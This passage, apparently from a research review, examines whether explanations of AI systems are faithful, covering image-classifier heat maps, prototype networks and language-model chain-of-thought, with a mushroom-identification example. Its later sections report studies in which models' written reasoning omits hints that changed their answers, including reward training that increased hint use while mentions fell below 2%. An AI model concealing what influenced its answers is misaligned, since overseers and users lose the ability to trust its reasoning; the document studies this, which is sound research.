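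The observer must also be independent of the model. Suppose the model cites diagnostic characters, but half the time the observer accepts the model's description without looking. Then 97.5% of right names and 52.5% of wrong ones pass, and a name that passes is only 94.4% likely to be right. This is slightly worse than when the observer always looks but the model cites characters that the look-alikes share.

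A failed check doesn't prove that the name is wrong. In the first row, 45 correct names and 60 wrong ones fail the check, so about 43% of the names that fail are correct. The forager should look again before calling the mushroom a death cap.

Confidence after a check also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. In a region where straw mushrooms are rare, the model might be right only half the time when it names one. With the same pass rates, a successful check of shared characters would raise confidence to about 70%, and a successful check of diagnostic characters would raise it to 95%.

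The calculation doesn't include how the model reached the name, so the percentages would be the same even if the features were unfaithful in every case. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose random highlights help users without showing what the model used.

### Tests that examine the model

To find out whether the gills influenced the name, an experimenter has to change what the model receives, or the model itself, and watch the output. Šekrst and Geld recall Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A commission of experts apparently verified the performance, but a researcher, Pfungst, later found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been responding to subtle cues in the questioner's posture, which checking the sums could not have revealed.

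**Changing a stated feature.** If the assistant cites pink gills, the experimenter can edit the photograph to make them white and see whether the name changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with text. The language model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed code containing the function randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but the model misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the parameters had the neutral names a and b and the arithmetic was the same, it made the error in only 1 of 30.

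This is good evidence that the parameter names caused the error. The repetition matters because a language model's answers vary, so a single change could be chance. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out edits that changed several things at once. Changing only one thing may be harder in photographs, where whitening the gills could also alter the light under the cap or produce an image unlike any real mushroom. Even a result without these problems supports only a claim about the model's behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues don't present their explanations as accounts of its internal computation.

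An unchanged name is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the gills, or another feature may have been enough by itself.

A version of the test that is easier to run inserts a random adjective before a noun in the question. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. If the answer stays the same, the test doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Mentioning the word doesn't prove much either, because an explanation that repeated the whole question would always pass.

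Researchers with access to the network can also change its internal state. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal feature associated with Texas by one associated with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This supports the claim that the model had identified the state as Texas before answering Austin. But such experiments take a lot of work for each question, and the researchers found the features in a substitute network trained to imitate the model.

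One way to test an explanation is to remove parts of the input, a method Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure. If the explanation is faithful, removing the parts it treats as most important should change the answer, and removing the least important parts should not. In the mushroom example, the experimenter could cover the gills with a grey patch. If the model still gives the same name, the visible gills were not necessary for it, although they may still have contributed.

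If the name does change, something in the covered area probably mattered, but the test doesn't show whether it was the colour of the gills, their spacing or the edge of the cap. The patch itself might also have caused the change. Covering an equally large area elsewhere helps rule this out. Some features are especially hard to hide. A patch over the ring of a death cap may make the stem look bare, like a straw mushroom's, and so change the feature instead of hiding it.

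Experimenters can also remove the written reasons. In the early-answer test, they compare the answer a language model gives on its own with the answer it gives after writing out its reasoning. If the two agree, the written steps may have been unnecessary. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, warns that the test measures whether the steps were necessary rather than whether they influenced the answer, and that asking for only the answer may change how the model processes the question. An assistant could also use the gills without writing anything and later report them accurately, so agreement doesn't prove that its reasons are false.

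**Predicting answers to new cases.** An observer sees the model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar one, first without the explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the benefit as the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The observers in this study were other language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a prediction test with people as well.

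The choice of new cases strongly affects the result. If they are too different from the original case, the observer needs information that the explanation couldn't be expected to include. For example, a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird outweighs a pea might give both weights. To predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore used cases from real datasets that mostly differed in no more than two features.

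An explanation might also help only because any sensible text about the case would. The researchers tested this by substituting explanations from another model that had given the same answer, and found the models' own explanations slightly more useful. They also note that their measure is an average, so it can't guarantee that any particular explanation is safe to rely on.

Even perfect prediction may not show which feature caused the answers. Suppose an assistant says that it recognises death caps by their white gills but actually uses the ring. If every death cap in the test has both features and every straw mushroom has neither, an observer who believes the explanation will predict every answer correctly. Only an unusual case, such as a death cap that has lost its ring, would reveal the mistake.

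Comparing explanations across cases can reveal contradictions between explanations that each seem reasonable alone. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the choice changed by chance, which a single answer to each version doesn't rule out.

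*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that a trivial change to a prompt could lead a model to give directly contradictory explanations. A warning sign for the forager would be an assistant that treats a missing ring as decisive for one mushroom and dismisses it for the next, without mentioning any relevant difference.

Consistency is much weaker evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a few well-chosen cases can disprove faithfulness by this method, but proving it would require a very large number of cases or even every possible input. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models to be consistent, but warns that a model can avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious, unhelpful answers. An assistant that always recited the field guide's rule for straw mushrooms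 would also be consistent, even if it used the lawn to identify them.

Zaman and Srivastava used their altered models to measure how well several of these tests work. They knew which explanation matched each version of a model, so they could count how often a test gave the faithful explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time. Word insertion, prediction and several tests that damage or remove written reasoning all often did no better than chance. The main experiments used two fairly small language models, and the results depend on the alterations having worked as intended. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a pass on any one of these tests as proof of faithfulness.

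### Does a verified justification make faithfulness unnecessary?

There is a good case that checking the stated features can prove a single identification correct. Once a competent person has excluded the look-alikes, learning that the assistant had really used the lawn wouldn't weaken those observations, just as a valid witness proves an answer whatever program produced it.

A correct result is less useful for predicting the next one. In the example, the assistant that takes names from the message will do as well as the other as long as foragers guess correctly. Its reasons will pass every check, and it may build an excellent record. But a forager who knew it was copying names would expect it to fail as soon as someone sent a death cap with the same hopeful message. Mehta similarly argues that a model that gives correct diagnoses with fabricated explanations is dangerous, because its supervisors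 can't use the explanations to predict how it will fail.

In the code example, a causal explanation would help someone predict similar errors. They could correct the range for that function by checking the arithmetic, but they would learn nothing about the model's other answers. If they knew that the parameter names had caused the error, they could expect it again with other names that suggest a range. Karvonen and colleagues found that the error did recur with the names `upper` and `lower`, and that `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it.

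Where every specimen is available and the check is strong, having an independent person check every identification can reasonably replace predicting the model's errors. Certifying algorithms work this way. But a check of features lets some wrong names through, and how many depends on the mistakes the model makes.

Suppose an assistant identifies straw mushrooms by their pink gills and sac, and people start using it where the straw mushroom's sticky-capped relatives are common. It will probably give these relatives the same name, and its reasons will pass an honest check because the relatives share the features it cites. If the share of wrong names that pass rises from 5% to 40%, the chance that a name that passes is right falls from 99.4% to 95.5%, even if the model is still right 90% of the time. Users could learn of this risk from a faithful explanation before the first mistake, because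 it would show that the assistant was not using the texture of the cap.

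## Do explanations of neural image classifiers show what the classifier used?

To find out whether an image classifier used a mushroom's gills or the lawn behind them, people usually use a heat map (also called a saliency map), which marks the parts of the photograph that supposedly influenced the classifier's score most. Other programs write a sentence about the picture. Some researchers build classifiers that compare parts of the picture with stored examples and show those examples as the reasons for their decisions.

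### Heat maps from gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived a simple heat map from a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. The size of a pixel's weight in such a classifier shows how much the pixel counts. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but it behaves almost as if it did when a particular photograph changes very slightly. These local weights are given by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel value increases.

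Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the map keeps the largest of the three gradients, ignoring plus and minus signs:

M(i, j) = max over k of |∂S / ∂x(i, j, k)|

Here S is the score for the name, and x(i, j, k) is the value of colour k at the pixel in row i and column j. If the score rises by 0.1 per unit of red, falls by 0.3 per unit of green and rises by 0.05 per unit of blue, the map gives the pixel a value of 0.3. The map doesn't show that this value came from green, or that more green would have lowered the score.

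A gradient also measures only the effect of small changes, which may not show what produced the score. Suppose a classifier's score for "paddy straw mushroom" equals the pinkness of the gills up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything pinker. If the gills have a pinkness of 2, the gradient is zero and the map leaves them dark, even though the score would be zero without the pink.

A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image x̄ to the photograph x. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula as

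IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the average gradient along the path is ½, so the gills get 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole score. But the values depend on the choice of blank image. If it is black, x − x̄ is zero at every black pixel, so those pixels get a value of zero even if the network relied on their being black.

Grad-CAM, which many recent studies use, starts from the network's last convolutional layer. This layer contains small grids, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM weights the grids by the gradients of the score and adds them. The resulting map is coarse, so it might show that the classifier used the underside of a mushroom's cap without separating the gills from the ring.

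### Hiding parts of the image

Covering the gills with a grey patch tests whether they mattered. *Occlusion*, used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), repeats this test for each part of the image. Each patch's value on the resulting map is the original score minus the score with that patch hidden. A 16 × 16 grid takes 256 extra runs of the classifier. A related method, LIME, hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model that predicts the score from the regions left visible.

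These methods measure real effects on the output, but the effects depend on what replaces the hidden part. Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, trained a network to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay. Masking the seals' bodies removed 97% of the detections and replacing the bodies with noise removed 80%, but blurring them removed only 21%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network relied on the outline of the body, which remains after blurring. They also warn that some of the loss may occur because the edited images are unlike the training photographs.

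### The sanity checks of 2018

A heat map that shows what a network learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network lost its trained weights. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, even when every weight was random.

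The positive and negative values on the Integrated Gradients map soon lost all correlation with the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird. This is partly because the formula multiplies the gradients by the photograph, which copies the photograph's shapes onto the map.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about what the labels mean, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an image of a handwritten zero. The researchers compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A map that traces a mushroom's ring and gills would look expert even if the network couldn't distinguish mushrooms from cars.

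Later work made the test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images, because its map for the trained network highlighted the right object and its map for the random network did not, so its earlier failure may have depended partly on the images. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the original test, but reports a 2023 finding that maps can remain deceptively similar because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation.

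Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the network's weights. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of diseases in radish, potato and pointed gourd, found that Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform when the network's final stages were randomised. This rules out the edge-detector problem for that classifier, but it doesn't show that the bright areas on the original maps decided the diagnosis.

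### Sentences about birds

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that wrote reasons for its bird classifications in the style of a field guide. For example, it wrote that a bird was a Kentucky warbler because it was yellow with a black crown and a black cheek patch. A classifier first chose one of 200 bird species. A language network then took the classifier's image features and the chosen name, and wrote the explanation one word at a time.

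Hendricks and colleagues trained their explanation system to write sentences that resembled what people had written about the same photograph and that let a separate program guess the species from the sentence alone. Neither reward depended on how the classifier had chosen the species. They distinguished "introspection", which explains how a model reaches its output, from "justification", which explains why the visible evidence fits the output, and said they aimed for justification.

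They also trained one system that saw only the species name and another that saw only the photograph, to find out whether the sentences described the photograph or the species in general. They scored the sentences by how similar they were to human descriptions of the same photograph, giving more weight to unusual phrases. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the sentences from five systems for 91 images.

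| What the system received | Similarity to human descriptions (higher is better) | Average rank from bird watchers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 43.8 | 2.92 |
| Photograph only | 42.0 | 3.11 |
| Both, with the full training | 56.7 | 2.78 |

The system given only the species name matched people's descriptions of the photograph slightly better than the system given only the photograph. Much of what people write about a bird evidently follows from its species. But the full system did use the photograph. The name-only system described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, while the full system mentioned the spot for a bird that showed it and left it out for one that did not.

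The name could still override the picture. When the researchers gave the system a photograph of a cliff swallow and the name "painted bunting", a much more colourful bird, it described colours that were not in the photograph.

In *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), some of the same researchers tried to correct this. The system now produced 100 candidate sentences for each photograph. A second program split the sentences into phrases such as "red beak" and located each phrase in the image. A third, the phrase-critic, scored how well the phrases matched the image. The researchers trained the critic partly on true sentences with one detail changed, such as "black head" in place of "red head". The system chose the fluent sentence with the best score.

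Human raters judged 2,000 images. The share of sentences with no wrong phrase rose from 52% to 62%, so more than a third still contained an error. In one failure, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the system described the beak as red.

The critic improved the sentences' grounding but gave no evidence that they were faithful. It had no information about which features the classifier had used, and it changed the reasons given for the classifier's decisions without changing the classifier.

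### Networks that compare parts with prototypes

A different design makes the reasons part of the decision. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs. One prototype matched the heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another matched the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the paper, argues against explaining black boxes after the fact when the stakes are high.

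ProtoPNet turns each part of the photograph into a list of numbers and measures its distance d from each prototype's list. It then converts the distance into a similarity score:

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. A distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. For each prototype the network keeps the highest score found anywhere in the photograph, and its last layer calculates the species from these scores alone. A report that a certain prototype scored 4.6 is therefore faithful. But a person who sees two bird heads side by side will also assume that the network found them similar for the reasons a person would.

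Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that this assumption can fail. They took photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to see. The network still classified the bird correctly, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the real head had received.

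That noise was designed to fool the network, but their other experiment used a fault that could arise by accident. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. The network gave high scores to compressed test photographs of those species and much lower scores to the uncompressed originals, although the two look almost the same to people. Its accuracy fell too, which suggests that it had learned to use traces of the compression. The explanation showed matching bird parts and gave no sign that compression had affected the scores.

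Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution based on their results, but they don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate. Even with a robust prototype, the user has to guess whether the network matched the colour of a wing stripe or its shape. Models trained to predict named features are meant to remove this ambiguity.

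### Tests on species and medical images since 2025

Recent studies often test heat maps by deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, a program hides the image bit by bit, starting with the areas the map ranks highest, and records the classifier's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, giving a low average. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked areas first, so a high average is better. Researchers compare both results with those of a random map.

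*BarkNet-Lite* (2026) ran these tests on a classifier that identifies trees in Bangladesh from their bark. Across 200 images, Grad-CAM scored 0.298 on deletion, against 0.342 for a random map, and 0.476 on insertion, against 0.354. The maps therefore carried some information about what the classifier used. The study attributes the modest differences to bark's texture, which provides evidence all over the trunk.

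The result of a deletion test depends on how the test hides parts of the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they replaced patches with an extreme black value, the heat maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as a random ranking (0.355). When they made the network ignore the patches instead, the two best methods scored 0.336, compared with 0.512 for a random ranking. From the first procedure alone, they might have concluded that all the maps were worthless. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

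Many studies check instead whether the map falls on the right object. *CHiQPM* (2025) reports that 83.4% of its bird classifier's Grad-CAM activation fell on the bird, compared with 75.8% for a standard network, and describes this as improved faithfulness. But if a classifier recognises a bird by the branch behind it, a faithful map should highlight the branch.

Results on mammograms show why the two measures need to be separate. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested three classifiers on 1,345 images containing cancers that radiologists had outlined. In 94% to 99% of cases, removing a map's highest-ranked pixels lowered the classifier's score more than removing its lowest-ranked ones, so the maps were faithful at least to that degree. But the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the cancer in only 58% of images of less dense breasts and 44% of images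 of dense ones.

Much of the difference between the two groups arose because dense breasts more often contained calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that the maps located less well. But the classifiers also relied less on the cancer in dense breasts. Jaheen found this by filling in the cancer with surrounding tissue and measuring how much the score changed. So some of the maps that missed the cancer may have correctly shown what the classifier used.

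The evidence is less favorable for vision-language models. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared two kinds of map for questions about chest X-rays. One showed the model's attention, the weights that control how much each image patch contributes to the next step of the computation. The other showed which patches changed the answer when hidden. For three versions of MedGemma and for Qwen3-VL, the two maps were slightly negatively correlated, from −0.05 to −0.17. The correlation was positive for LLaVA-RAD, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time.

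On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, about 0.06, but still too weak to make the maps useful. These models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared language models with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, and the Grad-CAM maps of both classifiers located diseased areas better than chance. But one classifier put only about 21% of its map inside the radiologists' outlines, no more than the best language model did. Its map also scored only 0.690 on an insertion test, against 0.666 for a random map. The better heat maps for ordinary classifiers therefore contain information about what the classifier used, but often not much more than a random map, and a user can't tell from a single map how far to trust it.

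### Shortcuts that heat maps have exposed

Defenders of heat maps can point to serious faults that the maps revealed and accuracy figures did not. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses well. Its heat maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags in the collection of almost 10,000 images. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's evidence for a horse weakened sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

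This classifier was of an older type. A neural network trained on the same photographs used the horse and rider, but it took a different shortcut with aeroplanes, recognising them partly by the plain blue borders that appeared when a program padded the photographs to make them square. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heat maps by eye, and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups.

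Similar faults can affect biological images. The seal detector sometimes mistook black ice for a seal, and Zhou and colleagues saw from the heat maps that it was responding to the dark patches. *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology* deliberately printed the correct label on training images of tissue and used Grad-CAM to show that the network was using the label. *The Herbarium 2021 Half-Earth Challenge Dataset* (2021) blurred the labels on its plant specimens to prevent this.

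In the horse example, though, the shortcut was visible, occupied one spot and appeared in the images the researchers examined. To test what happens when these conditions don't all hold, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them and had images that contained them. The maps worked less well for the blur and sometimes highlighted a shortcut that the network was not using.

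The researchers also asked 200 people to judge whether a classifier of dog breeds was fit for use. Heat maps did not help the participants detect the shortcuts, even when the researchers had told them what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

A heat map is therefore most useful for suggesting where to experiment. The strongest evidence against the horse classifier came from cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere. Researchers who already suspect the background can run such a test without a heat map. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) tests systems that recognise individual jaguars. It uses two altered versions of each photograph, one with the animal replaced by a black silhouette and one with the background removed.

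### Heat maps and couplets

Even a perfectly faithful heat map leaves out much of what a taxonomic key provides. *BarkNet-Lite* also compared maps for photographs that the classifier had misidentified. The maps for the wrong species and the right one highlighted the same patch of bark, so neither showed why the classifier had chosen one over the other.

Knowing which part of an image a classifier relied on can still be useful. In *Identification of hybrids between the Japanese giant salamander and Chinese giant salamander*, Takaya, Ise and Taguchi used Grad-CAM to show that their classifier relied on the pattern on top of the head. A volunteer can learn from this which part of the animal to photograph, but not which pattern marks a hybrid.

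In the mushroom example, the heat map could highlight the gills whether the classifier's output is "paddy straw mushroom" or "death cap". In the first couplet of the key, white spores lead towards the death cap and pink spores towards the straw mushroom, so the user knows what the spore colour rules out and can check it with a spore print. To get comparable information from the heat map, a researcher would have to change the gill colour in the photograph and rerun the classifier.

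## Do the written reasons of language models show what decided the answer?

A language model can state in words what a heat map leaves out. It can write that a mushroom's gills are pink, that a death cap's gills are white, and that the mushroom is therefore a paddy straw mushroom. When a model writes such reasoning before its answer, researchers have two main ways to test whether the answer depends on it. They can plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or they can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

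### Planting a hint

When the forager writes "I think this is a straw mushroom", the message gives the model a hint. Researchers add similar hints to test models, asking the same question with and without the hint. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggests, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added misleading features to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. For example, a question might include an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers but never appeared in the written reasoning. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the experiment tests a simple causal picture, in which the question leads to the reasoning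 and the reasoning leads to the answer. The results don't fit that picture, because a feature of the question affected the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the method on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned it 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. In another experiment, training with rewards made a model use hints more often, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

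Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. They came from nine families, and the largest had 685 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hint influenced 10,276 of them. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these influenced answers for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged the hint better than its size did.

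The rate also depended on the hint. The two lowest rates were 35.5%, when the reasoning had to acknowledge a supposed earlier answer by the model, and 53.9%, when it had to acknowledge a professor's opinion. The professor's opinion is the hint most like the forager's message.

It is hard to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall acknowledgment rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the professor's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance. A small difference between two models therefore means little, although the gap between 40% and 90% is too wide for the choice of method to explain.

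The forager's guess may be right, unlike Young's hints, which were misleading. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this also holds for photographs, a forager who guesses correctly is especially unlikely to learn that the assistant used the guess.

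Mehta reports lower rates. In tests of 11 models in December 2025, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7%. But this figure isn't comparable with the higher rates because it covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. Reasoning that leaves out a hint the model didn't use may still be faithful.

Mehta also tried to get the models to report hints more often. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%, but it also led them to report a hint in 68.2% of 220 control trials that had none. In a further experiment, the instruction lowered their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points.

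These false reports weaken another of Mehta's conclusions. After each baseline trial, the researchers asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models noticed the hints and chose not to report them. But a model that reports hints that don't exist may also say yes to a leading question, so the forager would learn little by asking the assistant whether the message had influenced it.

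### The part that users read

Reasoning models produce a long chain of thought and a shorter answer, and a user may read only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion study, covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Young searched both the chain of thought and the answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

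| Where the hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in about two thirds of these cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best rate in Young's other study, used hint-related words in its reasoning but not in its answer 92.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used no such words in 819 answers. At the other extreme, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer only 19.6% of the time.

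The figures are rough. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are ordinary words that could appear by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. A very short answer may leave out the hint because it gives no reasons at all. The study also counted every answer that matched the hint, including any wrong answers the model would have given without it. Still, the visible answer is clearly a worse record of what influenced the model than the reasoning behind it, and it is the text a forager is most likely to read.

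### Altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short chains of thought written by Claude models, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them, then checked whether the answer changed. In the mushroom example, an experimenter could change "the gills are pink" to "the gills are white" and let the assistant continue. If it now answers "death cap", that sentence can affect the answer. If it still answers "paddy straw mushroom", its answer may not have depended on that sentence, or it may have corrected the mistake using the photograph. If a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the answer, the model probably depended on the exact wording.

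Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of these changes varied greatly between tasks and also varied with model size. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its written reasoning more than others in the same family, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. A large model may depend less on its written reasoning because it can answer the question without it, but that doesn't make the reasoning false.

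Later studies examined when models settle on an answer. Boppana and colleagues (2026), cited by Young, used probes, small programs that read a network's internal activations, and found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing. Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the written steps influence the answer less and less after about 70% to 85% of the chain.

The same reasoning can pass an alteration test and fail a hint test. Suppose the forager's message leads the assistant to write that white gills are pink, and this sentence then leads it to answer "paddy straw mushroom". Changing the sentence would change the answer, so the sentence is a cause of the answer. But the reasoning leaves out the message, so a reader can't learn from it why the assistant misread the gills.

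### Which steps matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps without altering any text. They stopped a language model after each step of its reasoning and had it finish the solution 50 times from that point. The share of these attempts that ended in the model's original answer gives the value V of the text so far. The effect of a step a, written after the text s, is the change in that value:

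A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

The researchers called a step consequential if it very probably changed the value by more than 10 percentage points.

In a model's solution to one geometry problem, two sentences that raise a possible mistake look equally important on the page. After the one about the set-up of the problem, the chance of the model reaching its final answer did not change. After the one about the coordinates of point A, the model found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

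Du and colleagues used three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and 180 maths problems. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps written by the smallest model. The outcome was often predictable from the start. In 61% of the solutions the smallest model wrote with its "thinking" mode on, it was likely to reach the right answer from the first step onward. With the mode off, the figure was 24%.

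The model may still have needed the reasoning. Each of the 50 attempts contained further reasoning, so a necessary step that the model would have written anyway scores near zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that the model always evaluates correctly. Working out one part of it is necessary for the result, but writing that step down doesn't make the right answer any more likely.

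Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could find the consequential steps from the text alone. The readers were other language models, and without special training even the best scored far below the highest score the measurements allowed. The researchers trained some of these models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each rated most important. In solutions with a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions with a right answer, where a near-perfect reader could have reached about 72%.

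People might do better or worse than these models. But the result is a reason not to assume that the most impressive sentence in an assistant's reasoning about a mushroom determined the name it gave, especially when the name is correct.

The same method shows that reasoning can mention a hint without having much influence on the answer. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model 100 stories about everyday conflicts in which most people thought the story's author was in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting otherwise. The model said the author was not in the wrong 95% of the time with the cue, compared with 37% without it. The cue also reduced the share of responses containing at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most responses the cue had made the answer nearly certain before the reasoning began, so even a sentence that mentioned the cue had no effect on the answer.

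### What silence about a hint shows

Despite such results, researchers often present written reasoning as an explanation of a model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 treated the technique as a way to make models interpretable. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that critics have drawn too strong a conclusion from hint tests. These tests count reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer, which assumes that the network's computation could be written out cleanly as a series of steps. If the assistant cites pink gills and a bare stem, it may have used both even if the forager's message changed its answer, in which case its explanation is true but incomplete.

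How much the omission matters depends on what the forager wants to predict. From the stated reasons, the forager would expect the assistant to give a different name to a mushroom with white gills, which might be correct. The forager would also expect the same name for the same photograph without the message, which would be wrong. A hint test detects this error, but it doesn't show that the stated features had no influence.

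Arcuschin and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings too. This weakens another objection, that planted hints are artificial.

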